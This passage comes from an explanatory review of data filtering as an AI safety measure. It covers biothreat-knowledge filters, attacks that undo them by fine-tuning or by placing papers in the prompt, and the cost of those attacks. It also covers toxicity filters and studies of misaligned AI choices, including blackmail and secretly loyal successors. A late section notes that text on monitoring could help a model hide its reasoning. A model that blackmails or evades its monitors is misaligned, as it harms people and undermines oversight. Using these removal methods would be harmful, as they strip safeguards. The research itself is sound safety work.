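The researchers also made a version that hides the options. The model sees only the question $q$, and the software calculates how probable the model finds each possible answer $a$, averaged over its $|a|$ tokens so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage:

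$$\text{score}(a)=\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{j=1}^{|a|}\log\pi(a_j\mid q,a_{<j}).$$

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. This scoring method rules out comparing the options with one another, so questions with answers such as "all of the above" were removed, leaving 1,076 questions.

Without this cleaning, the filter would have seemed to remove less knowledge than it did. The model trained with the strong filter scored 39.9% on the original benchmark, well above chance. This was partly because it still got 49% on the 405 questions that are easy to guess, using test-taking skill that a data filter can't remove.

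Even so, the two cleaned tests give different results. The weak filter removed half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance on multiple choice and 84% of it when the options were hidden. The strong filter removed 42% of the lead on multiple choice and all of it when the options were hidden. Chen and colleagues' 33% reduction for weapons knowledge is measured the same way. Some guessing probably survives in the multiple-choice test, because a question stayed in if even one of the three models failed to guess it. Still, "close to chance" fairly describes only the results with hidden options.

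The researchers also checked whether the filtered model scored lower only because it had less practice with exam questions. They trained it and the unfiltered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about two points, so the gap between them is probably a real difference in knowledge.

That gap is between two weak models, though. The unfiltered model scored 43% on the cleaned multiple-choice questions, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size with far more training, scored 65%. *Deep Ignorance* therefore doesn't show how much a filter would remove from a model that would otherwise know the subject well.

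### Ten thousand steps of further training

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues protected the unfiltered model with *circuit breaking*, one of the strongest safeguards available after pretraining. It trains small additions to the network to scramble its internal activations on dangerous text and leave them unchanged on harmless text. A stronger version also trains against deliberate disturbances of the activations. Before any tampering, circuit breaking and filtering worked about equally well, though circuit breaking gave lower scores on multiple-choice questions and filtering gave lower scores when the answer options were hidden.

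They then attacked the models by training them twice on 24,453 expert-selected papers, for a total of 305 million tokens. This took about 10,000 steps of 16 passages, each 2,048 tokens long. The papers included the ones experts had used to write the exam questions, so the training material was close to the test itself. Earlier work on models of at least a billion parameters had stopped at 3,000 steps, and most safeguards had failed within a few hundred.

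The circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level early in this training. The filtered models also improved, but they still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model at the end. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, with no biology papers, was also enough to undo circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores.

The test lasted 10,000 steps and ended before the filtered models caught up. In a University of Oxford (2025) press release, Casper said the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That claim is too strong, because O'Brien and colleagues note in their own summary that every model improved under attack. They don't expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data, but they hope it will be enough against people who have little data.

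The filtered models also had other weaknesses. Directly disturbing their activations raised their multiple-choice scores considerably, but not their scores when the answer options were hidden. The researchers suspect that this attack led the models to use general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. Filtering also did worse than circuit breaking when the prompt contained 16 worked examples. Combining the two safeguards gave the best protection overall.

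The researchers also tried to go beyond filtering by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the dangerous papers with false information and mixing the results into the annealing data. They expected a model trained on false information to be harder to retrain than one that simply lacked the knowledge, but the false papers often raised scores on the benchmark. Even false text about viruses may familiarise a model with the vocabulary, which helps it eliminate wrong options.

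Researchers also disagree about what slow relearning proves. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that a model can contain no information from the removed documents and still learn them quickly, because relearning also depends on related knowledge and on how the parameters respond to training. It reports that a change in how the unfiltered model's parameters are set up, which takes little compute, reproduces the filtered model's apparent resistance. If that is right, some of the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* comes from the fine-tuning method the attackers used, and a better method could remove it.

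### Putting the missing facts in the prompt

An attacker may be able to get around filtering without any training, by putting the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of the dangerous papers. The filtered models scored close to chance when given only the question, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt also included the abstract.

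This is expected, because the filter removed facts about viruses but not the ability to read a passage and reason about it, which the model learned from the rest of its data. Circuit breaking did better here because it scrambles the model's activations whenever the subject comes up, regardless of where the facts came from. But an attacker can remove the circuit breaking by fine-tuning and then supply the abstract, and none of the models withstood that combination.

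How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the document. In a 2025 footnote, the researchers played the problem down, arguing that someone who can search for a paper and paste it into a prompt can also read it. That argument was reasonable for a chatbot that answers exam questions, but it is less convincing for a model that can find the papers itself, compare them and work through a long technical project.

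O'Brien (2026), the paper's lead author, has since withdrawn the argument. He now considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models and worries that the paper "painted a too rosy picture". As an example, he says he knows how to code but still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock.

The same weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its model's parameters private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving only vetted scientists access to a database of dual-use papers. The model would then be useful on the subject only when the company supplies the facts. Nobody can enforce this restriction once the parameters are public.

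### Protein models without viruses

Filtering is also the usual safeguard for open models of biological sequences. Evo 2's developers trained it on DNA but left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi). ESM3's developers trained the open version of their protein model without a large set of viral proteins. They reported that this made it much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with little loss on other proteins.

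Researchers have found weaknesses in the Evo 2 filter. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model on the excluded viral genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities. Scale AI, which tested Evo 2 with several universities and safety groups, found that harmful knowledge may persist in the model's hidden layers, where common techniques can recover it. But no unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison, so neither result shows how much knowledge the filter removed or how much of it came back.

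*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al.) supplied the missing comparison in October 2026. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with and without viral proteins in the training data. The models used ESM-2's design, which takes a protein as a string of amino acids and learns to fill in hidden ones.

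The researchers filtered the data using a public taxonomy of organisms rather than a learned model. They looked up each of about 50 million proteins and removed those from viruses. The broadest of several definitions they tried covered all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms (4.8% of the data), and the narrowest covered only families of viruses that infect humans (0.11%). These labels were much more accurate than a classifier's labels for web pages, so the study comes closer to showing what filtering could do with almost no labeling mistakes.

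Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but had little effect on their predictions for other proteins. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161, so the model typically gave the correct amino acid about 15% less probability. The loss on other proteins changed by less than 0.01. The narrowest filter had nearly two thirds of the effect on viral proteins while removing about a fortieth as much data.

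Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Maiwald and colleagues tested how well the models ranked mutations by their measured effects in the laboratory. For viral proteins, the rank correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest without filtering, but by only 0.071 when the training data contained no viruses. For other proteins, it rose by the same amount with or without filtering.

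The filter's effect varied widely between virus families, which the average does not show. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for more than half of the loss in ability to rank mutations, while the family that includes influenza was almost unaffected. A likely reason is that the unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, and a filter can only remove ability a model would otherwise have. A safety team that looked only at the average could conclude that the filter worked for a virus it had barely affected.

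### The price of undoing a filter

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed viral proteins until they matched the unfiltered models of the same size. The table gives the compute and cost needed to restore the ability to fill in hidden amino acids. Each figure is a range because they checked progress only at intervals. One exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations, and an hour on an H100 is assumed to cost four US dollars.

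| Parameters | Computation (exaFLOPs) | Cost |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 million or 35 million | under 0.04 | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

Undoing the filter cost less than 80 dollars, even for the largest model. Restoring the ability to rank mutations cost even less, about 16 to 23 dollars under the same assumptions.

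The study makes a similar estimate for the language models in *Deep Ignorance*: less than 100 dollars, given suitable data. This is easy to check. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the attack by O'Brien and colleagues needed

$$6 \times 6.9\times10^{9} \times 305\times10^{6} \approx 1.3\times10^{19}$$

operations. At about a third of a modern chip's peak speed, that is around 10 hours on one chip, or 50 dollars at five dollars an hour.

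The attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran cost 50 dollars, but it did not fully succeed, since the filtered models still performed worse than the unfiltered one at the end. Maiwald and colleagues nevertheless treat 50 dollars as enough to recover the lost performance. The cost of a full recovery is therefore unknown. It could well exceed 100 dollars, though it would have to be many times higher to be a problem for anyone with a modest budget.

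The two studies' findings are more consistent than their headline claims suggest. Nearly 10,000 steps of fine-tuning cost $50, or about half a cent per step. Removing a safeguard that fails after 300 steps therefore costs less than $2, compared with $50 for one that lasts 10,000 steps. Filtering is more than ten times as resistant as the alternatives, but they offered almost no resistance. Fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* also used only about 1/1,800 as much text as pretraining.

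Training steps are a poor unit for comparing studies because the number of tokens per step varies. The largest protein model recovered within 3,000 to 5,000 steps, while the attack on the language models used 10,000. But each of the protein model's steps covered eight times as many tokens, so it needed 2.5 to 4.5 times as much training data. Cost or total computation gives a better idea of who could carry out an attack.

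#### Would larger models be harder to retrain?

Recovery became more expensive as the protein models grew, costing 30 to 80 times as much at 3 billion parameters as at 150 million, a 20-fold increase in size. The larger models learned more from each step but had a larger gap to close. If the cost kept rising at the higher rate, recovery would cost around $70,000 for a model with 300 billion parameters, which would deter an individual but hardly a well-funded group. That estimate is a long extrapolation from one kind of protein model, with one training run per size.

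The initial effect of filtering also grows with model size in text models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, the compute slowdown rose with size to more than 7,000-fold. Results on relearning are less consistent. Larger protein models needed a larger share of the original training tokens to recover, which Maiwald and colleagues note is contrary to what Rathi and Radford found for text.

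A reader of O'Brien's earlier post about *Deep Ignorance* raised a different worry about scale, that a clever enough model could work out the missing knowledge from ordinary physics, chemistry and biology. There was little sign of this in the protein models. When a filter removed only some virus families, the damage mostly stayed within those families, and when it removed all of them, larger models didn't use other proteins to make up the loss. But those models only predict sequences. The worry is most serious for models that can reason through a problem at length, look things up and correct their own mistakes, and none of these experiments used one.

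Developers may be able to make relearning harder if they do more than filter the data. After the suppression training in *DETER*, a 1-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the 50-dollar attack, it would cost about 1,000 dollars, which is a real improvement but still not much of an obstacle.

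### What access to the removed data changes

None of these figures include the effort of getting the data. Maiwald and colleagues assume that the attacker already has the removed sequences, which is reasonable for proteins because most of the sequences are in public databases. In *Deep Ignorance*, the attackers had a collection that experts had already sorted. Someone without such a collection would have to know which papers matter, find them and separate them from a much larger body of ordinary biology. That could take far more effort than the 10 hours of training.

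For published science, filtering is probably only a temporary obstacle. The expert collection came from PubMed, a public index of medical papers. The web corpus that O'Brien and colleagues filtered is also public, so an attacker could run a similar filter over it and collect the kind of documents the developers removed. Many of these would be harmless, but an attacker can tolerate that. O'Brien and colleagues sensibly chose not to release the documents they removed, which makes this somewhat harder.

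An attacker without the removed data is in a much worse position, at least with text. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not measurably improve the filtered language models' knowledge of the forbidden subject. The results for proteins were less clear. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only, and its rank correlation for viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead. Data that a filter allows can therefore restore some of the ability that filtering removed, if they train the model on the same task.

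Filtering is most useful for knowledge that is hard to obtain. If the important documents are scattered, unpublished or difficult for a non-expert to recognise, an attacker can't use a filtered model as a guide to them. If the documents are public and easy to identify, the attacker can put them in a prompt for free or train the model on them cheaply. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that restricting access to the most dangerous sequence data could do more than filtering alone. Their models became good at a virus family mainly by training on that family, so restricted data would be hard to replace, but it is too late to restrict data on viral proteins already in public databases.

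## Does a model behave better if it has read less bad text?

Some developers filter data to change how a model acts, regardless of what it knows, so that it doesn't insult people, deceive its users or resist being switched off. Removing text that shows such behavior usually makes a model somewhat better behaved right after pretraining. However, the effect tends to shrink with fine-tuning, and in some experiments filtering made the finished model harder to correct.

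### Models imitate what they read

A model pretrained on many insults gives insults a higher probability, and later training doesn't fully reverse this. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which introduced a widely used set of text openings for testing toxicity, found that further training on selected text made models less likely to write toxic text unprompted, though some openings could still lead them to write it.

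In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured how a toxicity filter affects a model. They scored the documents in C4 with Perspective API, removed those above a threshold, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the rest. They also tried removing the lowest-scoring documents instead. In the table, lower is better for toxic output. The last column shows the score on a hard test of recognising hate speech.

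| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Toxic output, toxic openings | Toxic output, harmless openings | Recognising hate speech |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 84.6 | 41.8 | 84.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | 81.1 | 40.3 | 83.9 |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | 71.3 | 34.8 | 82.8 |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | 65.2 | 30.0 | 81.9 |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | 55.0 | 19.8 | 75.6 |
| Toxicity below 0.06 | 92% | 87.8 | 49.6 | 85.7 |

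The strictest filter more than halved toxic output after harmless prompts, but it discarded 39% of the corpus. After toxic prompts, toxic output fell by only about a third. These reductions may be overstated, because Perspective API both filtered the data and scored the output, as Detoxify did in the study by Korbak and colleagues.

Other filters can work against a toxicity filter. When Longpre and colleagues removed low-quality text instead of toxic text, toxic output rose by 7% to 11%. This may be partly because their quality classifier rated books highly, and books contain a lot of profanity and sex.

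### Stories about badly behaved AI systems

The web also contains a lot of text about AI systems, from murderous computers in films to models in research papers that deceive their developers. A model told that it is an AI assistant might behave like the AIs it has read about. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this self-fulfilling misalignment in *Alignment Pretraining*. They tested it by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI.

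Their filter matched keywords and used no learned model. It removed any document that mentioned terms such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "RLHF", or that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "manipulates". They designed it to catch all 230 of their labelled examples of misbehaving AIs and similar beings, and accepted many false positives. It flagged 9.3% of the web text, including a news report on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI.

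Two other models were trained on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. In one set of documents, AI systems faced a high-stakes choice and behaved badly. In the other, they behaved well and the text explained why.

The test had 4,174 questions with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, the model chooses between making its successor loyal to its developers' goals and making it secretly loyal to its own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the questions drawn from articles, but not in those drawn from textbooks. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models also had an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

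| Pretraining data | Articles, before | Textbooks, before | Articles, after | Textbooks, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Unfiltered plus bad examples | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Unfiltered plus good examples | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| Filtered plus good examples | 4.2% | 4.0% | 7.3% | 5.9% |

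Filtering lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 to 18 percentage points before fine-tuning, and by 6 to 8 points after it. Some of the gap before fine-tuning may come from the models' preference for the first or second option, regardless of content, rather than from their values. Every question appeared in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option would score 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest preference for one position, which pulls its score towards 50%.

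Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and filtering made little further difference after that. The gain on the textbook questions suggests that the model learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. But what it learned may still be fairly narrow, since the effect was much weaker when Tice and colleagues replaced the targeted documents with fiction about kind and loyal AIs.

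The model trained on bad examples throughout pretraining behaved better after fine-tuning than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure makes a behaviour easier for later training to target. But the result depended on timing. Models trained on the bad examples only near the end of pretraining still chose the misaligned action more than 42% of the time on the article questions after fine-tuning. Each condition had only one training run, so some of these differences may be noise.

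The effects of pretraining survived further training on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, which left the rates about the same. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips, all became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining mix consistently helped. Ordinary training can also reach similar scores. OLMo 2 7B, an open model of about the same size from the Allen Institute for AI, made the misaligned choice on 7.7% of the article questions when given the same instruction.

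Answering multiple-choice questions well is also different from behaving well. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a way to predict whether a fine-tuning dataset will make a model misbehave. Filtering data by these predictions often lowered misalignment on multiple-choice questions, but the benefit was unclear in tests of behaviour. Tice and colleagues relied mainly on multiple-choice questions because their models were too weak for realistic tasks.

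### Knowing what to avoid

The main argument against filtering is that a model may need training on bad text to recognise and refuse it. The last column of the Longpre table supports this. The strictest filter lowered the model's score at recognising hate speech by almost nine points, although the researchers had fine-tuned every model for that task. On two easier tests the drop was under two points. Removing the least toxic documents gave the best scores on all four tests, so a developer who wants a model for content moderation should probably keep toxic text in the training data.

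Recognising abuse can also help a model avoid it. In experiments by Maini and colleagues, a model trained only on the safest pages complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning than one trained on raw web text. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on how a model represents a concept.

They treat each concept $i$ as a direction $v_i$ in the model's activations, with length 1. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. The *entanglement* of a concept is its largest overlap with any other:

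$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|.$$

An entanglement score of 0 means the concept has a direction to itself, while 1 means it shares a line with another concept, so suppressing one also disturbs the other. In a tiny model with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. If toxicity works the same way, a model trained on little toxic text may store toxicity in a direction that overlaps with that of a useful concept.

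To test this on language models, Li and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4, plus varying amounts of posts from the forum 4chan, from none to 25% of the data. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including *steering*, which shifts a model's activations away from the toxic direction while it generates text, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They prompted the models with text from RealToxicityPrompts and from ToxiGen, a dataset about minority groups, and used Perspective API to score the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100.

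| Treatment | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

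Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, as expected. After every treatment, it was less toxic than the clean model. Steering worked best when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan. Above that share, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's.

Steering at the same strength did more damage to the 4chan model's general ability to predict text than to the clean model's, so the steering results are weaker than they look. With medium steering, the 4chan model's loss was 2.85, close to the clean model's 2.88 with strong steering. At those settings, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The DPO result is more convincing because the two models had nearly the same loss, and the 4chan model was less than half as toxic as the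 clean model on RealToxicityPrompts.

Li and colleagues also attacked the strongly steered models with strings found by GCG. The attack succeeded on 46% of harmful requests to the clean model and 38.5% of those to the other model. With only 200 requests, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

The paper calls its answer on filtering toxic data "definitive", which is too strong for results from small models and one extreme forum. C4 had also already been filtered, so the experiment tested adding concentrated abuse to clean text and gives less evidence about removing the ordinary abuse in a web crawl. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also turn off the steering, which leaves them with the more toxic model.

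Models that have seen less text about a topic don't always find it harder to refuse requests about it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removing medical tokens from the training data made models more likely to refuse health questions. This result may not apply to abuse, which is harder to filter than medical text because it often uses ordinary words.

### Image models trained on no flagged images

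If models produced unsafe content only by imitating unsafe training examples, a model that had seen none would not produce any. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *No Safe Dose* with a 1.2-billion-parameter image generator. A learned judge called LlavaGuard flagged 96,000 of their 7.94 million training images, or 1.2%, for content such as violence, nudity or self-harm. The researchers removed these images or added copies of them to raise their share of the training data. They generated 10,000 pictures with each trained model, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to produce something unsafe. The table shows the share of these pictures that LlavaGuard flagged.

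| Flagged share of training images | Harmless prompts | Adversarial prompts | All prompts | All prompts, after fine-tuning |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Filtering the original data lowered the rate on adversarial prompts by about a fifth, with no measurable loss of image quality. Filtering made no difference to people with harmless prompts. The share of unsafe images in the dataset mattered more than the number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to a rate of 26.2% in a dataset of one million and 20.6% in the full dataset.

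Images that the judge missed can't explain most of the remaining 16.6%. When Friedrich and colleagues removed every image that any of four judges flagged, they lost another 14.7% of the data, but the rate fell only to 13.6%. A model trained on 1.5 million real web images, filtered with LlavaGuard alone, did worse, at 23.1%.

The generator processes prompts with a text encoder, a separate model trained earlier on other data that had not been through the filter. With SafeCLIP, an encoder trained to unlearn unsafe concepts, the rate of unsafe output fell to 9.6%. Some of the remainder may be error by the judge that scored the output. A quarter of the way through training, the model with no flagged images had a rate of around 30%, about twice its final rate. It had seen no more unsafe images by that point than by the end of training, so the judge was probably misclassifying malformed pictures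 as unsafe.

Friedrich and colleagues think the generator also combines harmless parts into unsafe pictures. A generator that can draw a man, a knife and a red puddle can draw a stabbing if the prompt describes one.

Fine-tuning then undid much of the benefit. The researchers trained each model further on about 3,100 attractive images that all four judges had rated safe. The cleanest model rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, worse than the unfiltered model had been before fine-tuning. It still did better than the others, but by a smaller margin. This is probably because the models became better at drawing in general, including drawing what adversarial prompts described.

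### Facts have to be read, but conduct can be assembled

Bengio and colleagues judge that filtering works better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. The experiments mostly support this, though they use different measures and no study has compared the two directly. In *Deep Ignorance*, some of the loss of biology knowledge remained after a long attack. The behaviour filters left much of the behaviour in place, and a small amount of harmless fine-tuning weakened the effect of filtering in the image models.

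The filter's breadth probably matters less than the judgement implies. In Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, the narrowest filter had most of the broadest filter's effect on viral proteins. It seems to matter more whether the model can still learn the filtered material from the remaining text.

A technical procedure depends on details such as a temperature, a strain or the order of the steps. A model can't easily deduce these from other subjects, so it has to read them somewhere. An insult needs only a target and some unkind words, and both are common in ordinary text. To lie, a model only has to know the truth and be able to write something that contradicts it. Novels, court reports and history books all describe cruelty and deceit, and few developers would want to remove them. A model can even pick up another model's traits from text that shows no sign of those traits.

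The formula from Marosi and Antal's chess experiments expresses the same idea. If a filter removes every example of a skill, the share of the odds that remains is $\tau/(1+\tau)$, where $\tau$ reflects how much the rest of the data teaches the skill. That share was about 1.5% for the strong chess model. In the image study, filtering lowered the overall rate from 20.6% to 16.6%, which leaves 77% of the odds and would put $\tau$ at about 3.3. That would mean the rest of the system contributed about three times as much to unsafe pictures as the unsafe images did. This is only an illustration, because nobody has tested the formula on behaviour and the unfiltered text encoder inflates the figure.

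Filtering should work better for the kinds of bad behaviour that depend on specific knowledge. In the image study, nudity and sexual content rose closely with the share of flagged training images, while hate and self-harm showed no significant trend. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model has to see naked bodies to learn what they look like, whereas a scene is hateful because of its context. They recommend filtering hardest for the categories where examples matter.

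For language models, the closest equivalent may be text on how developers test and monitor AI systems. Such text could help a model hide its reasoning from the people checking it. Tice and colleagues see a case for filtering out detailed discussions of this monitoring, even though good examples worked better than filtering in their experiments. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* proposes something similar and predicts that its results on medical knowledge will carry over, but does not test this. Such a filter would also make the model less able to help with legitimate AI safety research.

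## What happens when a judge filters text written by another model?

In distillation, a judge can score the teacher's answers so that the student trains only on the high-scoring ones. This is easier in some ways than filtering web text, because every answer has a known prompt and the developer can always generate another. But the student can still acquire the teacher's traits even after the judge has removed every visible example of them.

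### Best-of-n and rejection sampling

For a prompt $x$ with answers $y_1,\dots,y_n$, best-of-n sampling keeps

$$y^*=\arg\max_{y_1,\dots,y_n} r(x,y_i).$$

In *rejection sampling*, the developer sets a threshold $t$ and keeps every answer that scores at least $t$. Developers often also use the name for keeping only the highest-scoring answer, as Meta did in 2023 for Llama 2, the open-weight model that made the approach widely known. Meta drew several answers to each prompt from its largest chat model, kept the one its reward model scored highest, trained on the selected answers, and repeated the process with newer versions. The smaller Llama 2 chat models were trained on the largest model's answers, so for them this was also distillation.

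Best-of-n suits reward models well because it only compares the scores of answers to the same prompt. For safety, a developer usually needs a threshold too, since even the best of ten answers may be dangerous. A threshold requires a judge whose scores are comparable across prompts.

A threshold also changes the mix of prompts. Suppose the teacher writes one answer per prompt, and 90% of its answers about cooking pass but only 10% of those about drug doses. The ratio of drug-dose prompts to cooking prompts then falls to a ninth of what it was. Sampling ten answers per prompt and keeping one that passes restores most of the original balance. If the answers are independent, at least one of the ten passes for $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, of the drug-dose prompts.

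A formula shows what the student learns from the answers that remain. Let $\pi_T(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the teacher writes answer $y$, and $A(x)$ the share of its answers to $x$ that pass. After rejection sampling, the answers follow the distribution

$$q(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}\pi_T(y\mid x)/A(x) & \text{if } r(x,y)\ge t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The filter raises the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor. If the teacher is twice as likely to write one acceptable answer as another, the training data keep that ratio, so any habit of the teacher's that doesn't affect the judge's score remains in the data. Best-of-$n$ shifts the balance among acceptable answers, more strongly as $n$ grows, but only towards those the judge scores higher.

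### Dropping prompts or changing the teacher

Fine-tuning data seem to be the right place to look for safety problems in at least one family of models. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) that two Gemini models with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT, or training on example answers) scored much like the finished versions on safety tests, so reinforcement learning had changed little. If a bad behavior comes from example answers, removing the bad examples ought to remove it.

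It often doesn't, and the same team at Google DeepMind investigated why in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026). They studied three traits that Gemini had and some other models lacked:

- **Negative emotion.** Someone repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong, and a judge rates the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.
- **Date confusion.** The model summarises documents from 2026, and a judge counts how often it doubts that the year really is 2026.
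- **Blackmail.** In a highly contrived scenario, the model has an opportunity to blackmail someone, and a judge counts how often it takes it.

The team trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 prompts from the fine-tuning data of the open model OLMo 3, changing only the answers. One set of answers came from the OLMo data and had been written by two other open models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote another set.

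Date confusion and blackmail persisted in students trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers and largely disappeared in those trained on OLMo's. With Kimi and GLM as teachers, students also tended to score higher on a trait when their teacher did. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's prompts to OLMo's, and the choice of teacher then made little difference.

The team next looked for the prompts that mattered most. For date confusion, they picked the 734 prompts where either the Gemini or the OLMo answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they picked the 540 where either answer involved roleplay. They then combined the two sets of answers in different ways:

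| Answers to the picked prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | OLMo | Present |
| OLMo | Gemini | Absent |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini | Almost unchanged |

Between 5% and 7% of the prompts were enough to cause each trait. Changing the teacher for those prompts removed the trait, but deleting them had almost no effect. This is probably because deletion leaves the student with no guidance on how to handle dates or roleplay, so it generalises from the thousands of Gemini answers that remain. Another teacher's answers show it what to do instead. This result is awkward for developers because most filters delete data.

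The researchers started with seven possible explanations. In three of them, the cause lay outside the answers: pretraining had fixed the trait, some unusual prompts caused it, or the prompts didn't specify the behaviour and the student did what it had learned in pretraining. Changing only the answers removed date confusion and blackmail, so none of these can be the main cause of those two traits, though the last might explain negative emotion.

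A fourth explanation was that the student learns from the data that it is Gemini, and then adopts everything it learned about Gemini in pretraining. The team considers a simple version of this unlikely, because the three traits responded differently. They also count the results as evidence against subliminal learning. That process passes traits between models with the same starting parameters, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different ones.

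That leaves two explanations. Very mild examples of the trait may escape the filter and add up, or the student may infer from the answers as a whole what sort of assistant would write them, and then act like that assistant in other ways. When the team mixed the two sets of answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with the share from Gemini. This fits both explanations, though the team counts it as mild evidence for the second. Blackmail rose with less Gemini data. Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts, each refused by one of the two models, were enough to raise it noticeably.

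Lack of ability might explain some of the blackmail result. The finished OLMo model almost never noticed that it could blackmail anyone, so the absence of blackmail means little. But the Gemini student trained on OLMo's answers noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other students, and was the least likely to act on it when it did. The post, which the team calls an informal update, covers one student model and a small fraction of a normal fine-tuning set, so the size of these effects in a full training run is unknown.

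### When does removing examples work?

These failures may have happened because the judge missed the relevant examples. In *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee tried several ways of finding such examples. They fine-tuned the midtrained OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of the official fine-tuning data. To save compute, they used *LoRA*, which freezes the model's parameters and trains a small set of added ones.

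They chose seven behaviours that seemed to appear with fine-tuning, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of a question, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour they scored every training document in four ways:

- A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the document and rated from −5 to 5 how far it might encourage the behaviour.
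- A *probe*, a simple classifier, looked for the behaviour in the model's internal activations.
- An activation method measured whether fine-tuning had changed the model's activations on the document in the same direction as on questions that bring out the behaviour.
- A gradient method called EKFAC estimated how much each document had influenced the model's answers.

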